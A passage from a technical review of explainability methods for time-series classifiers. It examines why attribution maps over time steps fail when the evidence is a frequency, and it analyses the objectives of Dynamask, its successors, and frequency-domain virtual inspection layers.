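A map that is "not interpretable" can still be correct. For a pure tone, even a correct time map covers the whole series, as the matched detector showed, so tasks 5–10 extend that result to networks that learned their own weights. Recurrent networks also have a problem called vanishing saliency. An LSTM's gradient has to pass back through 240 later steps to reach a shapelet in the first 60, and it can fade on the way, which may leave the map faint where the evidence is. This problem comes from the architecture and would arise however local the evidence was.

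Moving to the frequency domain would only partly solve the latent-feature problem. In tasks 6, 7 and 10 each series is a single sinusoid, so the frequency map from integrated gradients peaks at that sinusoid's frequency whether the network is using its frequency, phase or amplitude. Separating amplitude from phase would require scoring the magnitude and angle of each Fourier coefficient as two features.

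### Why bearings are instructive

Schröder and colleagues also used vibration recordings of bearings from Case Western Reserve University, a standard laboratory dataset for fault detection. They chose a real dataset with known latent patterns to show how serious the problem is in practice. Three networks learned the task well, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) of 96.1% for the LSTM with input-cell attention, 98.0% for the saliency-guided CNN and 99.9% for the TCN.

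In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring. If one ring has a pit, every ball that passes over it causes a small impact, and the housing rings briefly. Let $n$ be the number of balls, $d$ their diameter, $D$ the diameter of the circle through their centres and $f_r$ the number of shaft revolutions per second. For a bearing with a fixed outer ring and no axial load, the impact rates are

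$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\right).$$

In a bearing with nine balls and $d/D = 0.2$, turning at 30 revolutions per second, a damaged outer ring produces 108 impacts per second and a damaged inner ring produces 162. At 12,000 samples per second, that is one impact about every 111 samples for the outer ring and every 74 for the inner ring.

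Each impact is brief, so a good time map would have a short mark at every impact, unlike the flat map for a hum. But one impact looks much like another, so even a perfect mark on a single impact would not show which ring to replace. An engineer would have to measure the spacing between marks, 9.3 or 6.2 milliseconds, and know the formula. The spacing can be read from a time map if the map is clean enough.

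An attribution map over the plain spectrum has a similar drawback. Suppose the housing rings at 3,000 Hz and the ringing decays with a time constant of one millisecond. The spectrum for the damaged outer ring then has lines at every multiple of 108 Hz. The strongest is at 3,024 Hz, and the line at 108 Hz is only about a tenth as strong. The highest scores would probably cluster around 3,000 Hz, which depends on the housing and is the same for both faults, while the fault rate appears only in the spacing between the lines.

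Engineers get around this by taking the envelope of the signal, which follows the strength of the ringing and ignores its individual cycles. The envelope's spectrum has a clear peak at 108 Hz. But a virtual inspection layer needs an invertible transform, and the envelope alone is not invertible, so one would have to keep the discarded cycles as additional features. The impact rate also changes with shaft speed. At 20 revolutions per second, the same fault produces 72 impacts per second instead of 108, but still 3.6 per revolution. Impacts per revolution are therefore a better axis than hertz for a machine that changes speed.

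Bearing researchers had started to combine explainers with signal processing before 2023. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021) used the explainer Grad-CAM with signal transformations to find out what fault-diagnosis networks rely on, because these networks do extremely well on controlled laboratory recordings but little is known about how they would do in realistic conditions. This is also a reason for caution about the Case Western run. Engineers know which patterns distinguish the faults, but a network with 99.9% accuracy may be using some other regularity of the test rig, so there is no certain answer to check its map against.

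### The recommendations and their uptake

Schröder and colleagues advise against plain LSTMs because the convolutional networks were more reliable. They then suggest comparing maps from several families of explainer. If the maps highlight one segment, the network has probably learned a shapelet, and if they are unreadable, the evidence may be latent.

This is a reasonable first check, but it can mislead in both directions. An untrained network also gives unreadable maps, and a hum that lasts a tenth of a second gives a compact one. *Don't get me wrong* supports the advice to use several explainers. It compared nine on six real datasets with five metrics and found that none was consistently best. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* addresses the related problem of choosing an explainer for a given task. But comparing or choosing explainers doesn't help much if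 they all assign importance to time steps.

When maps are unreadable, they recommend counterfactuals, which are similar series that the network assigns to the other class. In the amplitude and phase tasks, plotting a counterfactual from a method called Native Guide over the original series showed the difference as a change in the height or position of a peak. This is probably the most natural display for those two features, because it compares whole waves without dividing credit among time steps.

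LASTS, a framework described in ERCIM News' *An explanation that LASTS*, also relies on counterexamples. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to encode the series in a latent space, and searches there for the closest counterexample. However, it computes its saliency map from the distance between the original series and the decoded counterexample.

To check whether a map can be trusted, Schröder and colleagues recommend faithfulness scores and sanity scores. For the sanity scores, they suggest keeping only the structural part of an image similarity index, because the other parts are meaningful only for images. If the maps still fail, they recommend networks with built-in explanations. They found input-cell attention consistently reliable, but attention weights over time steps still don't identify a frequency.

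Their last resort is to train the network on extracted features such as Fourier coefficients. A virtual inspection layer provides the same kind of map without retraining. *EXCODER* (2026) explains classifiers that work on discrete codes learned from the data, so users don't need to know the right features in advance, but a learned code may not correspond to a frequency.

The most direct follow-up is cross-domain integrated gradients, a redesign of the kind the 2023 papers proposed for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Kechris and colleagues also found that time maps were of limited use on real tasks. In a forecasting task, for example, the time map mostly highlighted the last few inputs.

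### A weak explainer or the wrong domain

One objection is that these explainers may be bad at time series whatever form the evidence takes. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) gives this objection some support, reporting failures even when the evidence was confined to a known region.

Most of their series have 50 features measured over 50 time steps. They added a constant inside a box covering certain features and steps for one class, and subtracted it for the other. They varied the box and the background noise to make 70 datasets, and reported results only for networks with over 95% accuracy. They tested a map by replacing the highest-scoring entries with fresh background noise, which avoids giving the network unfamiliar input.

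The explainers usually found the right time steps but then marked nearly all the features at those steps, including uninformative ones. For LSTMs, masking inputs according to the explainers' maps was hardly distinguishable from masking them at random. Ismail and colleagues got better results by scoring time steps first and then scoring features only within the important steps. For plain gradients on a TCN with a moving box, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.225 to 0.335, where 1 is perfect.

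That failure doesn't directly apply to the 2023 simulations, because those series have only one feature and so no second axis to confuse with time. When Ismail and colleagues unrolled images of handwritten digits into single-feature series of 784 steps, the TCN's maps were readable again, though this evidence is limited to a few examples judged by eye. A reviewer also objected that most of the benchmark's datasets were really images with one axis relabelled as time (NeurIPS, 2020). The published benchmark does include autoregressive and other temporal processes, but the class signal is still a constant added inside a box.

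Explainers have had mixed results on other tasks where the evidence is local. *Driving cell response through deep learning* used signals with a known informative region, and its class activation maps were high there and low or negligible elsewhere. *TimeX++* (2024), which proposes a competing explainer, shows an example in which integrated gradients marks overly large areas and Dynamask, a method that learns a mask, misses key segments.

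Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, provide a more direct test. They keep the trained network and the explainer fixed and change only the domain, using a virtual inspection layer. Their faithfulness score is the percentage of series whose predicted class changes when they set all the non-negligible entries to zero. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, the four explainers from the 2023 studies scored as follows with two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime:

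| Explainer | ResNet, time | ResNet, frequency | InceptionTime, time | InceptionTime, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51% | 98% | 42% | 90% |
| DeepLIFT | 52% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Kernel SHAP | 51% | 63% | 43% | 47% |
| LIME | 6% | 14% | 7% | 16% |

Integrated gradients improves so much when the domain changes that a weak explainer can't be the main problem. LIME is poor in both domains, at least with the default settings that Rezaei and Liu used. DeepLIFT does very well on one network and fails completely on the other, which suggests a problem with that combination of method and network.

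Seven of the nine explainers tested on the ResNet scored 51% or 52% in the time domain. These scores probably reflect erased recordings, not maps that are right half the time. If a map marks almost every step, zeroing the marked steps leaves a flat line, which the network always assigns to the same class. FordA has two classes, so the prediction changes for roughly half the recordings. The 98% can't arise this way, since erasing the whole spectrum leaves the same flat line.

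A problem with the baseline can also look like a problem with the domain. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, integrated gradients with the ResNet scored 5% over time steps and 54% over frequencies, but 100% over the differences between successive steps. These differences are still located in time, but zero now means "no change" instead of an arbitrary voltage.

An experiment should therefore vary both the evidence a task needs, either local or a frequency signature, and the domain of the attribution map, with the same explainer applied to the same networks in both domains. A weak explainer would do badly in every combination, while a wrong domain would hurt only where it doesn't suit the evidence. Because deletions aren't comparable across domains, each domain also needs its own random map for comparison and a baseline that represents the absence of what was deleted.

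The networks must also have learned every task and use the planted evidence to solve it. One can check this by changing only that evidence, for instance by shifting the dominant frequency from one class's range to the other's, and seeing whether the prediction changes to match. The LSTM that scored 52% on phase would fail this check, and the CNN that scored 62% on shapelets would probably fail it on most of those tasks.

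## Masks learned over time steps

Integrated gradients has no term that rewards a short or tidy map. Explainers that learn a mask minimise an explicit objective that includes such a term, so the assumptions about what a good explanation looks like are visible in the objective. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced Dynamask, the first of these explainers designed for time series, and most of the later ones build on it.

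### The objective, term by term

Dynamask fits a separate mask to each recording and leaves the trained model alone. For a single channel of $N$ steps, Dynamask uses gradient descent to find the weights $m_1,\dots,m_N$ that minimise

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_e + \lambda_a \,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} |m_{t+1}-m_t| .$$

The first term, $\mathcal L_e$, is the prediction error. For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy between the model's output on the original recording and its output on the masked one, so it is low when masking leaves the prediction unchanged.

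The second term is the area penalty. The user picks a fraction $a$ of the input to keep, and $r_a$ is a list of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones. The penalty sorts the mask weights from low to high and sums their squared differences from $r_a$, so it is zero only when the mask has the right number of ones and zeros. With $a=0.5$, the mask $(0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8)$ sorts to $(0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9)$ and incurs a penalty of $0.01+0.04+0.04+0.01=0.10$. Because of the sorting, the penalty doesn't depend on where the large weights are.

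The third term is the mask's total variation, which penalises jumps over time. Only this term favours a mask whose large weights are adjacent in time.

Every weight starts at 0.5. $\lambda_a$ grows by a factor of 100 or 1,000 during fitting, which typically takes 1,000 rounds. Early on, the prediction error dominates, and the weights of useful entries rise slightly above the rest. Later, the area penalty dominates and pushes the higher weights to 1 and the rest to 0, however small the difference between them. If the user has not chosen a fraction, Dynamask fits masks for a range of values of $a$ and keeps the mask with the smallest $a$ that brings the error below a threshold.

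Most of this design comes from work on photographs. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) describes two games that Fong and Vedaldi set up in 2017. In the preservation game, the mask keeps as little of the image as possible while holding the prediction steady, so the penalty is the sum of the mask's weights. In the deletion game, the mask removes as little as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible, so the penalty is the sum of $1-m_t$. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi replaced these sums with the area penalty in 2019 because, as Crabbé and van der Schaar explain, masks fitted with different penalty strengths were hard to compare.

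The smoothness term also comes from image attribution. In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the objectives for image masks and for Dynamask as one formula, with an error term, a size term and a term that penalizes irregular shapes. The size and shape terms suit photographs, where the evidence tends to be sparse and local.

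### Tasks that suit the assumptions

Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a formula instead of a trained network, so that they knew exactly which inputs mattered. Each input had 50 features over 50 time steps. In the rare-time version, the formula summed the squares of about half the features during five consecutive steps, so only about 5% of the entries mattered. They reported precision, the share of marked entries that matter, and recall, the share of important entries that are marked, each averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

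Every explainer had a precision of at least 0.99. Dynamask's recall was 0.68, while the others reached at most 0.16. In the rare-feature version, where five features mattered for half of the time, Dynamask's recall was 0.58 and the others again reached at most 0.16.

The gap in recall is less impressive than it looks, because integrated gradients lost for giving graded scores, even though those scores were correct. Averaged over all thresholds, recall equals the mean score of the important entries. For a sum of squares, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each entry exactly its own contribution, $x^2$. After scaling so that the largest score is 1, the mean over 125 such entries is about a seventh, almost exactly the 0.14 that Crabbé and van der Schaar report. Masks with values close to 0 and 1 do better on this measure, and the area penalty produces such masks.

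A second test used a recurrent network and series of 200 steps with three features. One feature never mattered, and a hidden state determined which of the other two mattered at each step. Dynamask had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for integrated gradients. Dynamask marked 32% of the entries as important, close to the one third that were, while integrated gradients marked 87%.

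Later work has not reproduced those figures well. Enguehard found a few problems in the original Dynamask code and, on a close copy of the task, measured a precision of 0.71 for Dynamask and 0.92 for integrated gradients. On their version, Liu and colleagues measured 0.36 for Dynamask and 0.93 for integrated gradients. Dynamask's recall was between 0.76 and 0.79 in both studies.

The hidden-state task is also the only one of the three in which Crabbé and van der Schaar used the jump penalty, with $\lambda_c=1$. It isn't an obvious choice, because the correct mask for this task changes often. With the transition probabilities in their appendix, the state changes about 36 times in 200 steps. Each change moves the evidence from one feature to another, so the correct mask has a total variation of about 72.

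The third test used 48 hours of measurements from intensive care patients and a network that predicts death in hospital. Crabbé and van der Schaar used the deletion game and marked a tenth of the entries. Replacing those entries with their time averages shifted the predictions more than replacing the entries that other explainers chose. The marked entries were more often in the last hours. Enguehard got a similar result with a different mask method and then checked it directly. Masking the last 12 measurements turned every prediction of death into one of survival, whereas masking the early ones changed little. The evidence in this task is concentrated in time, so a short mask describes it well.

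### What each penalty treats as likely

Minimising a sum of terms is the same as maximising a product of exponentials:

$$e^{-\mathcal L_e}\times e^{-\lambda_a \mathcal L_a}\times e^{-\lambda_c \mathcal L_c},$$

where $\mathcal L_a$ and $\mathcal L_c$ stand for the area and jump penalties without their weights. In Bayesian terms, the first factor plays the part of the likelihood, since it depends on the recording and the model. The other two depend only on the mask, so they act as a prior, a statement of which masks are plausible before any data come in. (The match is loose, because $\lambda_a$ changes during the fit.)

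The area prior favors masks in which a fraction $a$ of the steps have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. It treats all arrangements of those steps as equally likely, but it nearly rules out a flat mask. For $N=2000$ and $a=0.1$, a mask with every weight at 0.1 has a penalty of $a(1-a)N=180$, while one with 200 ones and 1,800 zeros has none. This is a problem for a steady tone, because the correct map is nearly flat over time.

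The jump prior encodes the assumption that evidence comes in few pieces. A 4 Hz tone that lasts 10 seconds and is sampled 200 times per second has 40 cycles of 50 steps each. Keeping five steps around every crest gives a mask with 40 pieces and a total variation of 80. One block of 200 steps in the interior has the same area but a total variation of 2. With $\lambda_c=1$, the prior makes the block $e^{78}$ times as likely as the crests, a factor of more than $10^{33}$.

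The prediction loss can hardly offset such a large difference in penalties. Suppose that the crest mask preserves the prediction perfectly, while the block leaves a two-class model guessing, with a cross-entropy of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The objective is then 80 for the crests and 2.69 for the block, so minimizing it selects the block, even though that mask is useless. For a linear detector matched to the tone, the crests would be the better choice, because with zeros in the gaps they retain about 19% of the output, compared with 10% for the block.

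Crabbé and van der Schaar describe this smoothness term as optional, justified either as a prior belief or as a user's preference, and they set $\lambda_c$ to 0 in the rare-time, rare-feature and hospital runs. Only the belief can be tested and found wrong. Using the term out of a preference for tidy maps produces the same smooth mask whether or not the evidence is smooth, and a reader who sees only the mask can't tell which part came from the model.

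### Keeping one second out of ten

Suppose a class depends on frequency and the recording lasts 10 seconds. With $a=0.1$, the jump penalty on and everything outside the mask replaced with zeros, the full objective pushes the mask towards a single one-second block.

If one class is a 1 Hz tone and the other a 4 Hz tone, one second is enough to tell them apart, since it contains one full cycle of the slow tone or four of the fast one. The toy network of Kechris and colleagues averages over time, so keeping only one second of a ten-second recording would shrink its main output to a tenth but still give the correct class the highest score. The same is true of nearly every one-second block, and at 200 samples per second there are 1,801 of them. Small irregularities in the recording determine which block the fit selects, and the growing area penalty turns that block's negligible advantage into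 a sharp mask boundary.

The jump penalty adds a bias of its own. A block that touches the start or end of the recording has only one edge, so its total variation is 1 instead of 2. All else being equal, the mask will settle at one end, and someone might reasonably conclude that the network relies on the last second. (This can't explain the late marks in the hospital data, where $\lambda_c$ was 0.)

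Such a block would look like a finding because it is compact and passes an insertion test, in which the model still predicts the class from the block alone. It also gets a perfect score on mask entropy, Crabbé and van der Schaar's measure of legibility, which is zero for any mask made only of ones and zeros. But the prediction wouldn't change if the block were moved elsewhere in the tone, or if it were deleted, because nine seconds of the tone would remain. The preservation game finds sufficient evidence, and the deletion game finds necessary evidence. For a single event these are often the same stretch, but in a steady tone a tenth of the recording can be sufficient while no particular tenth is necessary.

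The outcome is different if the tones are at 4.0 and 4.3 Hz. In one second they complete 4 and 4.3 cycles, and a filter tuned to 4.0 Hz responds to the second tone about 86% as strongly as to the first. Over the full 10 seconds the tones drift apart by exactly three cycles, and the response to the 4.3 Hz tone falls to zero. A one-second block therefore destroys most of the difference between the classes. (With no noise at all, one could calculate a pure tone's frequency from a handful of samples, so the limit applies to noisy recordings and to models that compare filter outputs.)

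With $a$ fixed at 0.1, Dynamask would still return a mask, and only the remaining prediction error would show that it had failed. If Dynamask searched for the smallest adequate fraction, it would probably stop near a third, since separating the tones takes about $1/0.3\approx3.3$ seconds. That block would be three times as long, and its position would be just as arbitrary.

A sparse mask can still work here. Keeping a tenth of a second out of every second also adds up to 10% of the recording. The ten pieces span nearly the whole 10 seconds, so they still capture the drift between the tones, and the 4.0 Hz filter's response to the 4.3 Hz tone over those pieces is again exactly zero. This mask has a total variation of 20, so with $\lambda_c=1$ it would score worse than a block. With $\lambda_c=0$, the objective no longer penalizes that variation. The problem therefore comes from requiring the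 few kept steps to lie together, rather than from sparsity alone.

Even the scattered mask explains little, because its regular spacing reflects a way of sampling the tone and doesn't indicate 4.0 Hz.

### What goes into the gaps

Dynamask offers three alternatives to replacing values with zeros: a Gaussian blur over time, a fade to the moving average around each step, and a fade to the average of past steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose them to test each value against its neighbours in time, such as when blood pressure rises suddenly.

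For a moving average of $2W+1=L$ steps, a tone with a period of $P$ steps keeps the fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi L/P)}{L\,\sin(\pi/P)}\right|$$

of its amplitude. With $W=10$, which Brüsch and colleagues treat as the default, the average covers 21 steps. The Gaussian blur in both synthetic experiments had a maximum width of one step, and it leaves a fraction of about $e^{-2\pi^2/P^2}$.

| Period in steps | Frequency at 200 samples per second | Left by 21-step average | Left by one-step Gaussian blur |
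|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9.5 Hz | 0% | 96% |
| 50 | 4 Hz | 73% | 99% |
| 200 | 1 Hz | 98% | over 99.9% |

The moving average removes a tone of period 21 completely but barely changes one of period 200. For the slow tone, mask weights of 0 and 1 give the model nearly the same input, so the prediction error barely depends on the mask and can't show whether the tone matters. Under a plain size penalty, the mask would be zero everywhere, and a reader would conclude that the tone is irrelevant. Under the area penalty, the mask would still mark a tenth of the steps, for reasons unrelated to the model.

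In the example of 1 and 4 Hz, replacing masked steps with a 21-step average preserves 98% of the 1 Hz tone and 73% of the 4 Hz tone even when every step is masked, so a model could probably still separate the classes. A narrow blur made more sense in the original experiments, where the inputs varied irregularly from step to step and a little smoothing removed much of the signal.

Enguehard raises the opposite problem. In a series with regular spikes, the third spike may be quite unimportant, but replacing it with a local average breaks the pattern. The model may react to the break, and the explainer then wrongly marks the spike as important. Another spike would be a better replacement. Enguehard argues that local averages suit images, where information is mostly local, but that series with long-range or repeating structure need a different kind of replacement.

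*TimeX++* reports a test on brain recordings with epileptic seizures that replaced the top 10% of entries and measured how well the classifier still performed. With Dynamask's masks, performance was 0.82 when the replacement was the feature's average and 0.36 when it was zero. Replacing randomly chosen entries gave 0.94 in both cases, so Dynamask did find entries that mattered, but how much they seem to matter depends heavily on the replacement value.

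### What the successors changed

Four later methods keep the learned mask over time steps and change the terms around it. Enguehard introduces ExtrMask, and Liu and colleagues introduce ContraLSP. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces TimeX, which TimeX++ revises.

| Method | Term for size | Smoothness over time | Replacement |
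|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | Fixed fraction $a$ | Jump penalty, optional | Blur or moving average |
| ExtrMask | Sum of the weights | None | Learned, with a pull towards zero |
| ContraLSP | Expected number of open gates | Learned trend function | Learned, with a pull towards dissimilar series |
| TimeX | Closeness to a keep rate $r$ | Jump penalty | Random values around the mean |
| TimeX++ | Closeness to a keep rate $r$ | Jump penalty | Generated series that resemble the data |

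ExtrMask constrains the mask the least. Enguehard omits the jump penalty and also drops the area penalty, because it isn't clear how to choose $a$ and tuning it means training many masks. A small recurrent network learns the replacement for masked values, and a penalty on the size of its output discourages it from copying the recording. On the hospital data, ExtrMask with the learned replacement beat every other explainer in the comparison, although using zeros as the replacement came close. Enguehard suggests that zeros worked because the measurements were standardised, so zero was the average over all patients.

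With a steady tone, the two penalties can also produce an incomplete map. Suppose that the model needs the whole wave. At Enguehard's default strengths, keeping a step through the mask adds a penalty of 1, and reproducing its value $x_t$ through the replacement adds $|x_t|$. The total penalty is therefore lowest when the mask marks only the steps where $|x_t|>1$. In a tone with a variance of 1, those are the half of the steps nearest the crests and troughs. The replacement network would supply the other half of the wave, which would not appear in the map.

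ContraLSP enforces sparsity more strictly, with a penalty that approximates the number of non-zero weights. It replaces the jump penalty with a small network that learns how sharply the mask should switch, given the trend of the series. Removing that network lowered precision from 0.98 to 0.92 on one simulated task and from 0.90 to 0.77 on another. The method still assumes locality, though more flexibly, because its smooth masks favour complete subsequences over scattered portions. Liu and colleagues credit these masks for the method's high recall and consider complete subsequences closer to what people need.

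ContraLSP tries to fill the gaps with values typical of dissimilar series. In the example, this would mean filling the gaps in a 1 Hz recording with a 4 Hz tone. If the mask kept only one second of the original, the other nine would contain the other class's tone. A model that averages over time, like the toy network, would change its prediction unless the mask kept more than half of the recording. The smallest adequate mask therefore grows from 10% to about 50% of the recording, although neither the model nor the recording has changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements may not always be strong enough counterfactuals, since the method doesn't use class labels.

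Queen and colleagues recognise the problem with sparsity most clearly. They write that time series often have "dense informative features", unlike images, and that the discriminative information is spread over many time steps. Yet TimeX looks for "succinct, connected regions". It treats each weight $\pi$ as the probability of keeping a step and penalises its divergence from a rate $r$ that the user chooses:

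$$\pi\ln\frac{\pi}{r} + (1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}.$$

With a low $r$, this term favours sparse masks. TimeX++ uses the same term with $r=0.5$ in all its experiments, which makes it equal to $\ln 2$ minus the entropy of the keep-or-drop choice. It is then lowest at $\pi=0.5$ and symmetric between keeping and dropping, so it isn't a sparsity prior, although the paper introduces it as a way to keep explanations compact. A flat mask at 0.5 incurs neither this penalty nor the jump penalty, which is an advantage for steady tones.

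The jump penalty is also weaker in these two methods, because they divide it by the number of entries. For the 10-second tone, the crests' extra total variation of 78 adds 0.039 times the penalty's weight to the loss, compared with 78 times the weight in Dynamask. The penalty helps when the evidence is a connected stretch. On heartbeat recordings, where the target was the sharp spike of each beat, removing the penalty from TimeX++ reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.61.

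TimeX and TimeX++ mainly address the problem that a masked series may look unlike anything in the model's training data. TimeX trains a copy of the model on masked inputs, and TimeX++ generates complete series that contain the marked parts and resemble the data. This should help with tones, since a second of sound surrounded by silence is unusual input. The choice of which block to mark is still arbitrary, because many different blocks could serve as the explanation.

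*TIMING* (2025) drops the learned mask and returns to integrated gradients, adapted to account for order in time. This removes the penalties on size and jumps, but the method still scores time steps and uses the usual baseline of zero. *ShapeX* makes the locality assumption stronger. It criticises earlier explainers for overlooking "the fundamental prior" that key shapelets predominantly drive classification, but that prior is false for a class that depends on a steady rhythm. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, which at least let the reader compare whole waves.

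### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to run Dynamask or its successors on classes defined by steady tones. The arbitrary block and the failure at 4.0 and 4.3 Hz follow from the objective, but nobody appears to have measured how often they occur with trained networks. Brüsch and colleagues argue that time masks assume sparse and localised evidence, but they compare only explainers that produce a map over frequencies, so their results don't test that claim.

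The closest experiment uses FreqShapes, a simulated dataset from the TimeX paper. Each series has 50 steps, and its four classes involve how often a short shape recurs. The area under the precision-recall curve, as reported in the TimeX++ paper for a transformer network, was:

| Explainer | FreqShapes |
|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 |
| TimeX | 0.83 |
| TimeX++ | 0.89 |

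Dynamask's score would be expected if its penalties clash with recurring evidence, but frequency can't be the whole explanation. Dynamask also scored only 0.14 on LowVar and 0.44 on SeqComb-UV, two other simulated datasets in the same comparison. TimeX and TimeX++ did well despite their jump penalty, which counts against the claim that time masks always fail when a class involves a rate.

FreqShapes is an easier case than a steady tone, though. Its answer key marks particular time steps, which is possible only because the evidence consists of separate events. The score measures only whether a map finds those steps, so a map could mark every event perfectly and still leave the reader to measure the spacing between them, as with the impacts in a damaged bearing.

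## Frequencies planted in synthetic series

For steady tones, the ground truth has to list frequencies instead of time steps. Vielhaben and colleagues built a benchmark with this kind of ground truth to test virtual inspection layers. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) reused the benchmark's design to test an explainer based on random masks.

### Sixteen classes from four frequencies

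Each recording has $N=2560$ steps and is a sum of sinusoids plus noise:

$$x[n] = \sum_j a_j \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k_j n}{N} + \psi_j\right) + \sigma\,\epsilon[n].$$

The frequencies $k_j$ are whole numbers of cycles per recording, from 1 to 59. The phases $\psi_j$ are random, and $\epsilon[n]$ is standard normal noise. (Both papers print $k_j$ in the denominator, which would give waves of at most one cycle per recording, but their spectra treat it as the number of cycles.)

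The class of a series depends only on which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 are present. Any subset is possible, which gives $2^4=16$ classes, and the network has to identify the subset from the time steps. The low-noise version has $\sigma=0.01$ and the noisy version has $\sigma=0.8$.

Even the noisy version is fairly clean. In the FreqRISE version, each recording has 10 to 50 sinusoids of amplitude 1. With 30 sinusoids, their combined variance is 15, and the noise adds 0.64, about 4% of the total. In the spectrum, each sinusoid peaks at a magnitude of 1,280, while the noise is typically about 40.

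The irrelevant sinusoids make this a better test than a single tone, where the frequency map from integrated gradients must peak at the tone whatever the network does. With the added sinusoids, a map that just copied the spectrum would have about 30 equal peaks, and the planted frequencies would account for only 13% of them even if all four were present.

A linear network can't solve the task because turning a recording upside down leaves its frequencies and class unchanged, but a linear detector gives the two copies opposite scores. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on a million recordings and reached 99.9% accuracy with low noise and 99.7% with more noise. Brüsch and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 100,000 recordings at each noise level. Both of their networks scored 100% on 1,000 noiseless test recordings.

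### Passing relevance through the inverse transform

A virtual inspection layer adds two fixed steps in front of a trained network. The first takes the DFT of the recording, and the second applies the inverse DFT. The network receives the same input as before, so its output doesn't change. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023), which applies the method to everyday sounds, calls the two steps an identity loop. An explainer can now score the Fourier coefficients because they lie on the path from input to output.

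With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), this means passing the scores back through one more layer. Suppose LRP has already given each time step a relevance $R_n$. Write each Fourier coefficient as $X[k]=p_k+jq_k$. For a real recording, the inverse DFT is

$$x[n] = \frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[p_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\right) - q_k\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\right)\right].$$

This is a linear layer with known weights, so $p_k$ contributes $\tfrac1N p_k\cos(2\pi kn/N)$ to sample $n$, and $q_k$ contributes $-\tfrac1N q_k\sin(2\pi kn/N)$. All the contributions to sample $n$ add up to $x[n]$. LRP divides $R_n$ among them in proportion to their size, then sums each coefficient's shares over all samples.

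The last step is to combine the two parts of each coefficient. With magnitude $r_k$ and phase $\phi_k$, we have $p_k=r_k\cos\phi_k$ and $q_k=r_k\sin\phi_k$, and the two contributions merge into a single cosine:

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{R_n}{x[n]}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\phi_k\right).$$

For example, suppose a sample has the value 0.5 because one wave contributes 2 and another contributes −1.5. If the sample's relevance is 1, the first wave receives 4 and the second receives −3. Scores this large are common where waves nearly cancel, and they can be interpreted only after summing over many samples. Under most LRP rules, the ratio $R_n/x[n]$ stays finite when a sample is close to zero, because $R_n$ is $x[n]$ times some finite number. Vielhaben and colleagues also add a small constant to the denominator.

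The total relevance doesn't change. Summing over all frequencies gives

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x[n]}\left[\frac1N\sum_k r_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\phi_k\right)\right] = \sum_n R_n,$$

because the expression in square brackets is the inverse DFT, which equals $x[n]$.

Vielhaben and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $\phi_k$, but their own formulas for the real and imaginary parts lead to a plus, which also appears in the equivalent formula from Kechris and colleagues. With a minus, the expression in brackets would be the recording played backwards, and the total would generally change.

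The formula for $R_k$ uses only the recording and its time-domain scores, not the network. The time map therefore already contains the information in the frequency map, but in a form that people can't read. A virtual inspection layer also can't repair bad time-domain scores, because errors in $R_n$ carry over to $R_k$.

### Uniform over time, peaked over frequency

Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the difference with a low-noise recording that contains all four planted frequencies. The relevance is spread rather uniformly over time but has clear peaks at frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53. They argue that the network's strategy is understandable only from the frequency map.

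The evidence against the time map is a single example judged by eye, because the benchmark has no ground truth over time. Brüsch and colleagues don't report a time map for these data. But *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) reports a similar result with convolutional networks and planted frequency bands. Its method looks for recurring patterns in a network's internal activations, then uses virtual inspection layers to locate each pattern in the input. The time-domain maps had no interpretable pattern, while the frequency-domain maps were concentrated in particular bands.

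Vielhaben and colleagues scored the frequency maps by localisation, the share of positive relevance that falls on the planted frequencies. Over 1,000 test recordings, LRP averaged 0.94 with low noise and 0.80 with more noise. Integrated gradients and gradient times input, each with a virtual inspection layer, scored the same.

They attribute this agreement to the network being only slightly nonlinear, which is hard to reconcile with the random phases. A weaker condition, negligible bias terms, would be enough. The three methods give the same scores in any ReLU network that meets it, however nonlinear the network is, as they do in the toy network for pure tones.

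The drop from 0.94 to 0.80 came from relevance assigned to frequencies above 60, where there is only noise. The gap disappeared when Vielhaben and colleagues left those frequencies out, so they must have held about 15% of the positive relevance, spread over some 1,200 entries. Each entry had well under a thousandth of the relevance of a planted frequency, so the peaks would still have been easy to see.

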